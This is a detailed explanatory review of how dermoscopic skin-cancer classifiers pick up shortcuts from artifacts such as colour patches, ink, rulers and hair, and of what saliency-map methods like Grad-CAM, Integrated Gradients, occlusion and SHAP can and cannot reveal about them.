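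The patches explain only part of that difference. Even after inpainting removed them, the network correctly classified 78.8% of the benign lesions that had had a patch, compared with 53.7% of those photographed without one. Nauta and colleagues suggest that patches may occur more often beside moles that are easy to recognise as benign. Photographs with patches may also have something else in common, such as a camera or clinic, that inpainting does not remove.

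The insertion test has a similar complication. Nauta and colleagues checked whether the patches had an effect only because they covered useful skin. When they inpainted the same areas without adding a patch, the large drops did not occur, so the patches themselves were responsible. But a network trained on images with all the patches painted out still reclassified 33.5% of the malignant images as benign when patches were added. It could not have learned to associate patches with benign lesions, so it may have reacted to an unfamiliar object. The 69.5% therefore measures the total effect of patches on the network, and only part of it reflects the shortcut learned from the data.

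Newer models have the same weakness. *S²COPE* (2026) tested a small classifier built on the outputs of a large vision-language model (a model trained on both images and text), using 29,967 ISIC images. Inserting a patch made the classifier mislabel 74.9% of the malignant images it had classified correctly. The corresponding figure for Nauta and colleagues' network is about 78%, so starting from a large general-purpose model did not give much protection. The small gap between these figures means little because the datasets and methods differ.

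*Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) reports that another ISIC classifier scored 87.5% on a set of images with patches and 61.5% on a set without them. This is weaker evidence that the classifier relies on the patches, because the two sets contain different lesions and the ones with patches may be easier to classify.

### Adding one artifact at a time

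Cutting and pasting works well for stickers, which have a sharp edge and a uniform colour, but ink and gel are harder to add convincingly. In *A Study of Artifacts on Melanoma Classification under Diffusion-Based Perturbations*, Jin and Ghassemi (2025) added a single kind of artifact to an existing image using a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to turn random noise into a picture step by step. This gave them pairs of images for comparing a classifier's scores with and without that artifact. They used images from ISIC 2018, HAM10000 and PH2, a smaller dermoscopic collection.

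The classifiers were most sensitive to ink, rulers and patches. This agrees with the Heidelberg and colour-patch experiments, even though the artifacts were added differently. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) also links blue and purple skin markings to predictions of malignancy in general-purpose models that accept both text and images.

Jin and Ghassemi also ran a test similar to the occlusion experiments, training networks on whole images, on lesions alone and on backgrounds alone. Whole images gave the best results. This is consistent with Bissoto, Valle and Avila's finding that their network lost 4.8 points on ISIC without the real background. Both results are ambiguous because the surroundings might contribute medical information, spurious cues or both. A developer who crops every image to the lesion may therefore see accuracy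 fall on a standard test set, and cannot tell from that alone whether the classifier has got worse.

They also filtered the images by spatial frequency, which separates broad areas of colour and shade (low frequencies) from fine detail such as sharp edges (high frequencies). The low frequencies were essential for predicting melanoma, which suggests that the classifiers were not relying mainly on fine lines such as the ticks on a ruler. The classifiers may still have relied on artifacts such as dark corners and large colour patches, since these are also broad areas of colour.

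Tests of this kind depend on the diffusion model changing only what the researcher intended. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, found that it can also change other features substantially. Their model had a separate control for each feature in the seven-point checklist. When they turned up the control for pigmentation, an independent network's reading for pigmentation rose by 3.2 standard deviations, but its reading for blue-whitish veil rose by 7.2. A classifier that responded to this edit might have been responding to the veil.

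The problem may be smaller for artifacts, because an ink mark is more separate from the lesion than a pigment pattern is. Simulation is another way to avoid the problem. *OASIS* (Sizikova, Saharkhiz and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator that renders artificial skin with and without rulers, hair, colour charts and dark frames. The team used it to improve the outlining of lesions, but did not measure how much classifiers rely on the artifacts.

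Rahman and colleagues also trained 18 classifiers on images with randomly shuffled diagnoses, so these classifiers could not learn what melanoma looks like. The edits still changed their scores by statistically significant amounts, so significance alone is not evidence that a classifier has learned a cue. The size of the response was more informative. Turning up the pigmentation control raised the melanoma score in all 15 classifiers trained on real ISIC 2020 diagnoses, by about four times as much as in the shuffled ones after correcting for differences in scale. Networks trained on public images therefore seem to respond to the lesion as well as to its surroundings. Tests of ink or rulers would be more convincing if they showed that classifiers trained on real diagnoses react to the artifact much more strongly than those trained on shuffled diagnoses.

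## Does hair mislead classifiers?

Heat maps of skin-lesion classifiers often highlight hair, but some maps may highlight any thin dark line, so the claim that hair misleads the network needs separate evidence. Hair could become a shortcut if it appears more often with one diagnosis than another. It could also hide the lesion's border or pigment network, which would be a problem even for a network that had learned no shortcuts. Finally, it could reveal something about the patient's age, sex or body site, which may be legitimate evidence.

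### Is hair associated with a diagnosis?

Mikołajczyk-Bareła, Ferlin and Grochowski (2025) compiled artifact labels for 2,001 benign and 2,000 malignant images from the 2019 and 2020 ISIC datasets in *Targeted Data Augmentation for Improving Model Robustness*. The last column of the table, calculated from their artifact counts, gives the AUC of a rule that classifies images only by whether the artifact is present.

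| Artifact | Share of benign images | Share of malignant images | Malignant share divided by benign share | AUC of the artifact alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black frame (dark corners or edges) | 5.2% | 26.1% | 5.01 | 60% |
| Ruler | 21.1% | 29.3% | 1.39 | 54% |
| Hair | 47.9% | 43.4% | 0.91 | 52% |

Hair is very common but only weakly associated with the diagnosis. It is slightly more common in benign images (p < 0.01 if the images are treated as a random sample). Doctors may be more likely to move or clip hair before photographing suspicious lesions, but the counts can't show this. A network that learned this association would give hairy lesions lower melanoma scores, so it would tend to miss cancers rather than raise false alarms. Colour patches are a far stronger cue, with an AUC of about 73% in the images that Nauta and colleagues downloaded.

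A network can detect hair. The hair detector that Bissoto, Valle and Avila trained on ISIC images had an AUC of 94.0% on ISIC and 87.0% on the Atlas, a much smaller drop than for their ruler detector. Hair presumably looks much the same in every clinic, while rulers differ by manufacturer. If a classifier learned to use hair, hair would probably affect its scores in new clinics too.

A weak correlation between an artifact and malignancy does not rule out that a classifier relies on the artifact. Mikołajczyk-Bareła and colleagues inserted rulers into test images and found that most of the classifications that changed went from malignant to benign, although rulers were more common in the malignant images they had counted. They trained the networks only on the 2020 dataset, where the association may differ, but the result shows that artifact counts can be a poor predictor of how a network behaves.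 They also inserted black frames, which changed between 7% and 67% of classifications depending on the network. They did not insert hair. In Jin and Ghassemi's experiments with added artifacts, the classifiers reacted most strongly to ink, rulers and patches.

### How software removes hair

Hair can also cover the lesion. According to *Advancing dermoscopy through a synthetic hair benchmark dataset*, hair often hides critical details and can make dermatologists less confident in their diagnosis. Many developers therefore remove hair from images before giving them to a classifier.

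DullRazor, a method from 1997, is still in use. Pritam, O and Jain (2025), in *SkinGenBench*, describe its main steps, and Truong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Less Is More*, give exact settings for their version:

1. Convert the image to greyscale, so that each pixel has a brightness from 0 (black) to 255 (white).
2. Make a copy in which any dark detail too narrow to contain a square of 17 by 17 pixels takes on the brightness of its surroundings. This operation is called closing.
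3. Subtract the original from the copy. The difference is large wherever there was a narrow dark detail.
4. Mark every pixel with a difference above 10 as hair.
5. Inpaint the marked pixels, using colours from the pixels around them.

For a greyscale image I, steps 2 and 3 together form the black-hat transform:

B = closing(I) − I

Suppose a hair with a brightness of 60 crosses skin with a brightness of 180. Closing raises the hair to 180, so B is 120 and the software removes the hair. But a pigment network line with a brightness of 150 on skin at 170 gives a B of 20, which is also above the threshold. None of the five steps checks whether a dark detail is long and continuous like a hair, so the software can also erase network lines, streaks and small dots, which are among the structures doctors use to recognise melanoma.

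The method can also leave hair behind. It detects details darker than their surroundings, so it misses pale hair on darker skin. Sizikova and colleagues note that traditional methods perform poorly on thin or overlapping hairs and on hair close to the colour of the skin.

Even when the software finds every hair, inpainting only estimates what was underneath. *Advanced Deep Learning Models for Melanoma Diagnosis in Computer-Aided Skin Cancer Detection* states that existing methods do not restore the lost colour contrast and texture. Hair removal may keep hair from affecting a classifier's output, but it cannot recover a border or pigment network that the hair covered.

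Newer methods use neural networks to find and replace the hair. *An Encoder-Decoder CNN for Hair Removal in Dermoscopic Images* (Talavera-Martínez et al., 2020) describes one such network, which compresses an image into a smaller set of numbers and builds a new image from them. Training it to remove hair requires pairs of images of the same lesion with and without hair. Real photographs of this kind are scarce, so researchers usually add artificial hair to hairless photographs and train the network to reproduce the originals.

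According to Sizikova and colleagues, hair added in this way can look unrealistic because it does not interact with the light that fell on the skin. Their simulator avoids this by rendering skin and hair together under the same light. The other hair datasets they list are small, with 252 to 1,064 images each. A learned method can also replace a real streak with plausible skin, and a natural-looking result would make the mistake harder to spot.

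### Do classifiers improve when the hair is gone?

The most favourable result shows almost no effect from removing hair. Quishpe-Usca, Cuenca-Dominguez and colleagues (*The effect of hair removal and filtering on melanoma detection*, 2024) trained AlexNet, an older convolutional network, on untouched images and on four versions with the hair removed. Accuracy was 91.1% on the untouched images and between 90.0% and 91.3% on the others. They conclude that hair removal combined with a wavelet filter, which reduces fine noise, improves the classifier.

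That improvement amounts to 2 more correct answers on 1,000 test images. The published percentages imply 5 fewer false alarms but 3 more missed cancers (435 of 500 detected instead of 438). Differences this small could easily be due to chance. Each version combined hair removal with a filter, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of hair removal.

Quishpe-Usca and colleagues also cite earlier studies that reported clear gains from hair removal. In one of these, the researchers combined hair removal with a new mix of hand-designed and learned image features, so the gain may have come from the features.

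Pritam and colleagues found a small loss instead. They trained five networks to distinguish five diagnoses, using 14,116 images from HAM10000 and a newer ISIC collection, with and without DullRazor. The percentages they report correspond to these counts in a test set with 313 melanomas:

| Network | Melanomas detected, original images | Melanomas detected, after DullRazor |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 176 | 154 |
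| ResNet-18 | 158 | 155 |
| ResNet-50 | 233 | 217 |
| VGG16 | 198 | 191 |
| ViT-B/16 | 215 | 210 |

All five networks detected fewer melanomas after DullRazor processing, and none had a higher specificity to offset this. Their agreement is limited evidence because all five were tested on the same images and the table gives only one result for each. DullRazor was also meant to remove ruler marks, so removing hair may not account for the whole change. Pritam and colleagues suggest that the software sometimes removes texture useful for diagnosis, and advise using it conservatively.

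Truong and colleagues took more care over the test set. HAM10000 contains several photographs of some lesions, and in an existing split, 765 lesions appeared in more than one of the training, validation and test sets. A network can score well on such a test partly by recognising lesions it has already seen. Truong and colleagues kept all photographs of a lesion in the same set, then trained a small network to outline each lesion and assign it one of seven diagnoses.

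With DullRazor alone, accuracy fell from 83.1% to 81.0%, about 32 more mistakes on 1,503 test images. Macro-F1 fell from 0.680 to 0.644. For each diagnosis, this measure combines the share of cases detected with the share of detections that are correct, then averages the results so that rare diagnoses count as much as common ones. These figures come from a single training run. Across three runs on unprocessed images, macro-F1 had a standard deviation of 0.020, so a drop of 0.036 is suggestive but not conclusive.

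They also repeated training three times with DullRazor followed by a contrast adjustment. Average macro-F1 fell from 0.692 to 0.636, a clearer loss. But the contrast adjustment also reduced macro-F1 when they tested it alone in a single run, so DullRazor probably caused only part of the loss.

Outlining lesions is a different task from diagnosing them, and better outlines do not guarantee better diagnoses. *Supervised Saliency Map Driven Segmentation of the Lesions in Dermoscopic Images* (2017) reports that an older method outlined lesions best after hair removal and colour correction. In Truong and colleagues' experiment, DullRazor left the overlap between the predicted and true outlines almost unchanged (0.933 in both cases), but the diagnoses got worse. Losing fine lines inside a lesion can leave its outline intact but may remove detail needed for diagnosis.

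Removing hair might reduce accuracy because the software damages the image of the lesion, or because it removes hair that the network was using as a cue. The weak correlation between hair and malignancy makes damage the more likely explanation. But hair could correlate more strongly with some of the seven diagnoses than with malignancy, which would fit the differences between diagnoses that Buler and colleagues found for artifacts in general. Running DullRazor on hairless images would help decide between these explanations, because any loss of accuracy there must come from damage.

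None of these experiments measures how much hair harms a classifier by hiding the lesion, since inpainting does not recover what was hidden. Adding hair to a hairless image would be a better test, because the original shows what the hair covers. Sizikova and colleagues produced 10,000 simulated hair images that could be used this way, but did not use them to test diagnoses.

### Hair as a sign of age, sex or body site

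Hair across a lesion may mean that the lesion is on the scalp, and grey hair suggests an older patient. *Conditional Dependence Tests Reveal the Usage of ABCD Rule Features* (2021) reports that skin-lesion classifiers use the patient's age and skin colour, and notes that an image can reveal both, for example through body hair. This is evidence that age affects the classifiers' scores, but it does not show that the information about age comes from hair. It could also come from wrinkles or sun damage.

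Dermatologists also consider age and body site, so a network that uses hair as a guide to them is not necessarily relying on a spurious cue. It may still make mistakes when hair is a poor guide, for instance if a patient shaves.

The small overall correlation could also hide larger ones at particular body sites. For example, hair might appear in 60% of melanoma images and 40% of benign images from the legs, with the shares reversed on the back. With equal numbers of images from each site, hair would appear in half of the melanoma images and half of the benign ones, so the overall correlation would be zero. A network that could recognise the body site could still use hair as a cue at both sites. Researchers could check for this by counting images with hair separately for each body site, age group and sex.

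### What clipping the hair would show

The evidence that hair misleads classifiers is much weaker than the evidence for ink, rulers or colour patches. Adding ink, certain scale bars or colour patches to images of the same lesions changed many classifications. The evidence on hair consists of a small correlation and a few experiments in which removing hair either barely changed accuracy or reduced it.

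Hair is so common that even a small effect on classifiers would matter. If ink is as rare in clinics as in the ISIC images, its large effect lowers overall specificity by only about one percentage point. Hair appears in nearly half of the benign images that Mikołajczyk-Bareła and colleagues counted, so a drop of only about two points in images with hair would reduce overall specificity just as much.

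A clinic could measure hair's effect on a classifier's score by photographing hairy lesions before and after clipping the hair. Unlike inpainting, this reveals the real skin underneath, and the patient, body site and diagnosis stay the same. Clipping is preferable to shaving because a razor can redden or cut the skin, which might also change the score.

Clipping hair in two stages would help show whether the classifier uses hair as a shortcut or hair hides the lesion. The photographer would take one picture with all the hair in place, another after clipping only the hair around the lesion, and a third after clipping the hair over it. If the score changes after the first clipping, the network must be responding to the surrounding hair or the skin it covered, because the view of the lesion is the same. A change that appears only after the second clipping would suggest that hair had been hiding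 the lesion, though the network might also be responding to the hair over the lesion.

The clinic would also need to repeat the photograph of each lesion without clipping the hair. At the 7.5% rate of change that Zimmermann and colleagues measured between ordinary photographs, about 15 of 200 benign moles would change classification, probably in both directions. If clipping made another 20 moles change from suspicious to benign, about 27 would change to benign and 8 to suspicious, a split unlikely to occur by chance. Benign moles can only reveal false alarms, so the test should also include lesions due for surgery, some of which will turn out to be melanomas. The melanomas matter most if networks have learned the association between hair and benign lesions in the ISIC images, because hair would then make a melanoma look safer than it is.

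## How is a saliency map made, and what does a highlighted hair or ruler mean?

To make a saliency map, software calculates a number for each pixel or region of a photograph, turns the numbers into colours, usually with red for the highest, and lays them over the image. Different methods produce similar-looking maps but measure different things. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every method relies on assumptions. The designer has to decide, for example, what the image would look like without a feature, or which altered images to compare with the original. Two methods can therefore give different results about whether a hair matters to the same prediction, even if neither contains a mistake.

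### Methods based on gradients

The simplest method is the input gradient, which *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) used to make maps for individual images. For a pixel with brightness xᵢ, it is

gᵢ = ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

The gradient at a pixel is the rate at which the melanoma score rises as that pixel gets brighter. *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (2017) explains that, for small changes to the image, the network behaves almost like a weighted sum of the pixels, with the gradients as the weights. But removing a ruler is not a small change, so the gradient may be a poor guide to how the score would respond.

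*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives an example in which the gradient fails completely. A score rises from 0 to 1 as an input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. When the input is 2, the gradient is zero, although the entire score comes from that input. Ink could have the same effect in a skin-lesion classifier. If a faint mark is enough to push the score to its maximum, making a dark mark slightly darker doesn't change the score, so the ink isn't highlighted in the map.

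A common variant multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value. In a weighted sum, this product is exactly what each input contributes to the total. In a neural network, it only roughly approximates that contribution, and it is still zero wherever the gradient is zero.

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed Integrated Gradients to solve this problem. The method compares the photograph x with a baseline image x′, often a completely black one:

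IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In practice, the software fades the photograph in from a black baseline, runs the network on 20 to 300 of the intermediate images and averages the gradients. It then multiplies each pixel's average by the difference between that pixel's value in the photograph and in the baseline. These products add up to f(x) − f(x′), so the map divides the difference in score between the photograph and the baseline among the pixels. Ink that has already pushed the score to its maximum still gets credit, because the average includes gradients from before the score levelled off.

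A black baseline is a poor choice for studying several of the artifacts in dermoscopy. A black pixel does not differ from the baseline, so its value in the saliency map is zero even if the classifier relies on it. Dark corners are nearly black, and dark hair and ruler ticks can be too, so the map will tend to understate all of them. Using a blurred copy of the photograph as the baseline would help with thin hairs, because blurring removes them, but not with large dark corners, because they would still be dark in the blurred copy.

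### Grad-CAM

Many recent skin-lesion papers use Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) developed for convolutional networks. It works on the output of a late layer rather than on the pixels. Each filter in that layer outputs a small grid, called a feature map. Let Aᵏ be the feature map of filter k, Z its number of cells, and y the melanoma score before the network converts it to a number between 0 and 1.

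1. Calculate how strongly y responds to each cell of a feature map, and average over the cells. This gives the filter a weight: αₖ = (1/Z) · Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ
2. Multiply each feature map by its weight, add them all up and replace negative values with zero: L = max(0, Σₖ αₖ · Aᵏ)
3. Enlarge the result to the size of the photograph.

A bright region is one where filters that raise the melanoma score gave strong outputs. Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative values to show only the regions that support the chosen diagnosis.

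In the experiment by Nauta and colleagues, adding a colour patch made a classifier miss most of the cancers it had recognised. A Grad-CAM map for melanoma could leave such a patch blank, because the patch counts against melanoma. To find the patch, a researcher would have to make a map for the benign diagnosis or reverse the sign of the gradients, as Selvaraju and colleagues suggest for highlighting evidence against a diagnosis.

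### Methods that cover parts of the image

Occlusion needs no gradients. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) describes covering part of an image and recording how the output changes. For a region r,

Oᵣ = f(x) − f(x with r covered)

Repeating this across the image produces a map. Of the common methods, occlusion comes closest to measuring how much the classifier relies on a region, because it changes the image and runs the classifier again. But the grey square adds a new object with sharp edges rather than showing the skin without the ruler. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that the score may drop simply because the network was not trained on anything like the altered image.

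Covering one region at a time can also miss cues that duplicate each other. Suppose a ruler or an ink mark alone is enough to raise a score from 0.2 to 0.8, and an image contains both. If either one is covered, the other keeps the score at 0.8. Occlusion therefore gives each a value of zero, although together they raise the score by 0.6.

LIME and SHAP deal with this by covering several regions at once. LIME divides the image into patches of similar colour and makes many copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out. It then finds the weighted sum of patches that best predicts the network's scores on these copies, and these weights form the map.

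SHAP estimates Shapley values, which come from game theory. If regions are added to a baseline image one by one, each addition changes the score by some amount, and a region's Shapley value is its average effect over all possible orders. In the example above, whichever cue is added first raises the score by 0.6 and the other adds nothing, so each has a Shapley value of 0.3. There are far too many orders to try them all, so software samples some of them and usually works with regions rather than pixels.

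Shapley values and Integrated Gradients both add up to the difference between the model's scores for the input and the baseline, but they can divide that difference differently. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a score equal to the smaller of two inputs, 1 and 3. With a baseline of zero for both, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the input of 1, while Shapley values split it equally. The researchers call the choice between these answers "somewhat subjective".

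### Three rankings of the same lesion and ink

A toy classifier shows how much the choice of method can matter. Let m be the number of melanoma signs in a lesion and k the darkness of an ink mark, from 0 (no ink) to 1. The score is

f = 0.1 · m + 0.5 · (2k − k²)

The second part rises steeply with the first trace of ink and levels off as the ink gets darker. For a benign mole with three signs and an ink darkness of 0.8, the score is 0.30 + 0.48 = 0.78.

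| Method | Value for the lesion | Value for the ink | Higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.10 | 0.20 | Ink |
| Gradient times input | 0.30 | 0.16 | Lesion |
| Occlusion (set to zero) | 0.30 | 0.48 | Ink |

With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags this mole. Without the ink, the score would be only 0.30 and the classifier would clear it. The ink caused a false alarm, yet gradient times input ranks the lesion first. A doctor who saw that map might conclude that the classifier had detected something suspicious in the mole itself.

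The gradient ranks the ink first here, but it would not for a darker mark. At k = 1 the curve is flat, so both gradient-based values for the ink are zero, although removing the ink would now lower the score by 0.50. Integrated Gradients would give the same values as occlusion in both cases if the baseline had no signs and no ink, because this score is the sum of two separate parts. Real networks combine features in more complicated ways, so the methods can disagree more. Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM with occlusion on 2,510 everyday photographs and found an average rank correlation of only 0.254, where 1 means the same order.

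### Why Grad-CAM cannot single out a hair

A network such as ResNet-34 reduces an image of 224 by 224 pixels to a grid of 7 by 7 cells by its last convolutional layer, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels. If the image shows 14 mm of skin across, each cell is 2 mm wide. A hair 0.1 mm thick would be less than two pixels wide and would fill about 5% of a cell that it crossed in a straight line. Grad-CAM gives each cell a single value, so it cannot separate the hair from the skin and any pigment beneath it.

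The software enlarges the coarse grid by blending neighbouring values, which produces smooth shapes that make the grid easy to overlook. VGG16 has a finer grid of 14 by 14 cells, but each cell is still about ten times as wide as the hair.

Grad-CAM is more informative about a ruler at the edge of the photograph, because the ruler and the lesion can fall in different cells of the map. Even then, the filters in a late layer respond to patterns across much of the image, so a cell may be bright partly because of something outside it.

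Selvaraju and colleagues add detail by multiplying the Grad-CAM map by a much finer one from guided backpropagation, a variant of the input gradient. The combined map can trace individual hairs. But they also found that guided backpropagation produced nearly identical pictures for "cat" and "dog" in a photograph containing both animals, so a sharply drawn hair in a combined map may have little to do with melanoma in particular.

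Input gradients and Integrated Gradients give a value for every pixel, so they can in principle distinguish a hair from the pigment beside it. The detail in an occlusion map depends on the size of the square used to cover parts of the image, and a square large enough to cover a whole hair would also cover much of the lesion.

### Why a hair or ruler might light up

The most obvious explanation for a bright ruler or hair is that the classifier uses it, and sometimes this is right. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to distinguish doctors from nurses in pictures from an image search. Grad-CAM highlighted faces and hairstyles, which suggested that the network was judging by gender. They then counted and found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added female doctors and male nurses to the training images, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose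 from 82% to 90%. Most of the evidence that the network had relied on gender came from the count and the retraining rather than from the map.

A highlight can also come from the mapping method. *CAMEO* reports that Grad-CAM++, a later version of Grad-CAM that weights the filters differently, responds strongly to sharp, high-contrast edges, and gives this as the reason its maps kept highlighting a ruler in the upper right corner of HAM10000 images. This is plausible, because Grad-CAM methods multiply a filter's weight by its output, so a very strong response to an edge can make a region bright even if the weight is small. But the paper also describes rulers as a shortcut for classifiers, and the highlight alone cannot show which explanation is correct.

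The colour scale can make a weak influence look strong. Warmer colours on the Grad-CAM maps in *DVM-SLC* mean stronger relative activation. If the software rescales each map so that its highest value is red, images with melanoma scores of 0.05 and 0.95 will both have a red region.

Sometimes the bright region contains real evidence as well as the artifact. For example, a hair may cross an irregular border, or a ruler may lie on sun-damaged skin. When the map is coarse, this overlap is hard to rule out for any hair that crosses the lesion.

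The classifier might also respond to the hair or ruler because it carries information about the patient or the lesion. Hair can be a clue to age or body site. A network could use the spacing of a ruler's ticks to work out the magnification, then estimate the lesion's diameter from its apparent width. That would be a medically sensible reason to rely on the ruler, but it is not clear that any network makes this estimate.

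Removing or altering the artifact can help distinguish between these explanations. If the highlight comes only from the mapping method, removing the artifact should leave the melanoma score unchanged. If the classifier treats any ruler as a sign of melanoma, removing the ruler should lower the score. If it uses the ruler to estimate lesion size, moving the ticks closer together should also change the score, because the lesion would seem larger.

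A missing highlight is just as ambiguous. *SegMan-based dual-prior network with boundary-augmented hybrid attention for robust skin lesion segmentation* interprets weak Grad-CAM responses to body hair and skin texture as a sign that its network relies mainly on the lesion. That may be true, but the response to hair would also be weak if hair lowered the output, or if its effect were lost within one of the map's large cells.

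Some published maps do not describe the model that makes the diagnosis. In *Interpretable multimodal fusion for skin lesion classification*, the maps come from a network that extracts features from the image, while a separate pair of classifiers uses those features to make the final diagnosis. *Integrating features of radiomics and CNN models for early skin cancer detection* used final classifiers that could not pass gradients back to the image, so it gave the feature-extracting network a new final layer, trained it on ISIC images and made maps from that network instead. Such maps can show what information the features contain, but the final classifier might not use a ruler that the map highlights, or might rely on one that the map does not highlight.

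### When the surrounding skin is evidence

Pigmented actinic keratoses show why a highlight outside the lesion is not always a sign of a shortcut. In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020) made Grad-CAM maps of all the HAM10000 images for a ResNet-34 trained on that dataset. They used hand-drawn outlines to separate each lesion from its background, then divided the map's average brightness in the background by its average brightness in the lesion. The lesion was brighter on average, but the ratio was higher when the network predicted actinic keratosis (0.48) than for other diagnoses (0.32).

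In *Human and artificial intelligence make a great team*, Tschandl, Rinner and Kittler say they looked there because they knew networks were much better than experts at recognising these lesions, and suspected that people concentrate on the lesion and overlook the sun damage around it. They therefore tested whether the same clue would help people.

After a 30-minute introduction to dermoscopy, 189 medical students diagnosed 25 images, including 6 actinic keratoses. The lecturer then told them to look for sun-damaged skin around actinic keratoses, and they repeated the test. The share of actinic keratoses they recognised rose from 32.5% to 47.3%, and their overall accuracy rose from 55.2% to 59.1%.

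The students saw the same images twice, and no comparison group repeated the test without the tip, so practice could explain part of the improvement. But practice should have helped with the other diagnoses too. The 6 actinic keratoses account for about 3.6 of the 3.9 points gained overall, so accuracy on the other 19 images hardly changed. This also makes it less likely that the students simply chose actinic keratosis more often, because they would then have got more of the other lesions wrong.

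The experiment is good evidence that the skin around an actinic keratosis contains useful information, but weaker evidence that the network uses sun damage. Tschandl and colleagues write that attention to the background is "not necessarily a Clever Hans predictor", a reference to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language. The network could have been responding to some other sign that an image came from the Queensland practice, which supplied nearly all the images in this class. Lesion size could also affect the ratio, because with a 7 by 7 grid, more of a small lesion's brightness spills over its outline.

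It would help separate these explanations to test the network on lesions from the same practice that are not actinic keratoses, some surrounded by sun-damaged skin and some not. If the network wrongly predicted actinic keratosis more often on sun-damaged skin, the practice could not explain the difference.

### Cleaning a map is not the same as changing a model

The method in *CAMEO* illustrates the difference because it includes both steps. Attia and Mukherjee developed it to find the lesion in each training image without anyone outlining it by hand. They made Grad-CAM++ and Integrated Gradients maps with a classifier trained on equal numbers of melanomas and other lesions from HAM10000. Because the maps kept highlighting rulers in the upper right corner, they set both maps to zero in the top 30% and right 40% of the image. They then averaged the two maps and turned the brightest areas into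 a mask of the lesion.

Blanking the corner of the saliency map changes neither the photograph nor the classifier's weights, so the score stays the same. A classifier that relied on the ruler still does, but the map no longer shows it. Blanking is reasonable if the map is only used to find the lesion, but it would mislead a doctor or regulator who took the map as an explanation of the diagnosis.

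The classifier changed only when Attia and Mukherjee retrained it. They copied each image, kept the lesion as it was, painted artificial skin in various tones over the rest, and added the copies to the training set. To test both classifiers, they placed 150 lesions on backgrounds of six skin tones. The original changed its diagnosis in 19.8% of cases and the retrained one in 5.4%.

This is direct evidence that the retrained classifier relies less on the background, though the test probably favours it because its training had included artificial skin of this kind. On 100 real photographs of darker skin, it classified 66 correctly and the original classified 64. The tests varied skin tone rather than rulers, so they do not show whether the retrained classifier still responds to a ruler.

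The maps contributed little to the improvement. Replacing the background with random colours worked as well as replacing it with realistic skin tones, and the masks were not very accurate. Their average overlap with hand-drawn outlines (the shared area divided by the combined area) was 0.43, while a simple method that separates dark pixels from light ones scored 0.55. Noise too faint to see also changed about a quarter of the maps substantially.

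Attia and Mukherjee also found that, on unaltered images, 55% of the Grad-CAM++ signal fell inside the lesion for the original classifier and 44% for the retrained one. Someone who chose the classifier whose maps focused more on the lesion would have picked the original, whose diagnosis changed more often with the background.

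## When do saliency maps reveal a shortcut, and when do they miss it?

Saliency maps have helped researchers find shortcuts, mostly when the cue was confined to one part of the photograph and the researchers compared many maps. They work much worse when the cue affects the whole image or the reader does not know what to look for. They can also highlight an artifact that the classifier ignores.

### Comparing maps with what people mark

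In *Agreement Between Saliency Maps and Human-Labeled Regions of Interest*, Singh, Lee and colleagues at Google (2020) looked for shortcuts by measuring how far a classifier's saliency maps differed from human judgement. The classifier took one to six ordinary photographs of a skin problem, plus patient information such as age and fever, and chose among 26 conditions and a class for everything else. Its first choice was right in 66% of cases.

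For 1,309 randomly chosen cases, three people outlined the regions of interest in the photographs. Singh and colleagues made an Integrated Gradients map of each photograph and used a threshold to turn it into an outline. They then compared this with the area that most of the graders had marked, using the Dice score:

Dice = 2 · |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

If the map's outline A covers 400 pixels, the human outline B covers 600 and they overlap by 300, the score is 0.6. The second measure was a rank correlation, which does not depend on the threshold. Each case received the score of its best photograph.

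Singh and colleagues found that the maps sometimes highlighted normal anatomy, such as hair, nails and lips. They rightly treat these as only candidate spurious associations. Hair is real evidence in pattern baldness, one of the conditions the network had to recognise. For other conditions, the network might use hair or lips as cues to which part of the body is shown.

The method can also miss cues. It scores each case by its best photograph, so a patient with five maps centred on hair and one centred on the rash would seem unproblematic. If a map highlighted a hair or ink mark inside the human outline, that would not reduce agreement.

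### Clustering thousands of maps

Someone who checks maps one at a time may never see a rare cue. Wegley and colleagues found ink in about one in forty of the 2019 ISIC images. At that rate, a random sample of 20 images has a 60% chance of containing no ink. A single map with a bright ink mark would also be easy to dismiss as an oddity. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) likewise argues that individual heat maps cannot establish that a model consistently avoids shortcuts.

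Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues proposed a way to examine many maps together in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019). They called it spectral relevance analysis. The version in *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025), a study of brain scans, shows the usual steps:

1. Make a map for every image. The usual method is layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the output score among the units in the layer below, then repeats this down to the pixels while keeping the total the same.
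2. Shrink the maps to save computing time.
3. Group similar maps with spectral clustering. This treats each map as a point linked to the others, with stronger links between more similar maps, and separates the points where the links are weak.
4. Choose the groups that stand apart most clearly and average the maps in each.
5. Plot the groups in two dimensions and inspect them.

One common measure of similarity between maps hᵢ and hⱼ is

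wᵢⱼ = exp( −‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σ² )

The similarity between two maps is 1 if they are identical and falls towards 0 as they differ more, with σ setting how fast it falls. If a third of the maps for benign lesions have a bright top corner and the rest do not, those maps will be strongly linked and tend to form a group. The researcher can then spot the corner in the group's average map instead of looking for it in thousands of separate ones.

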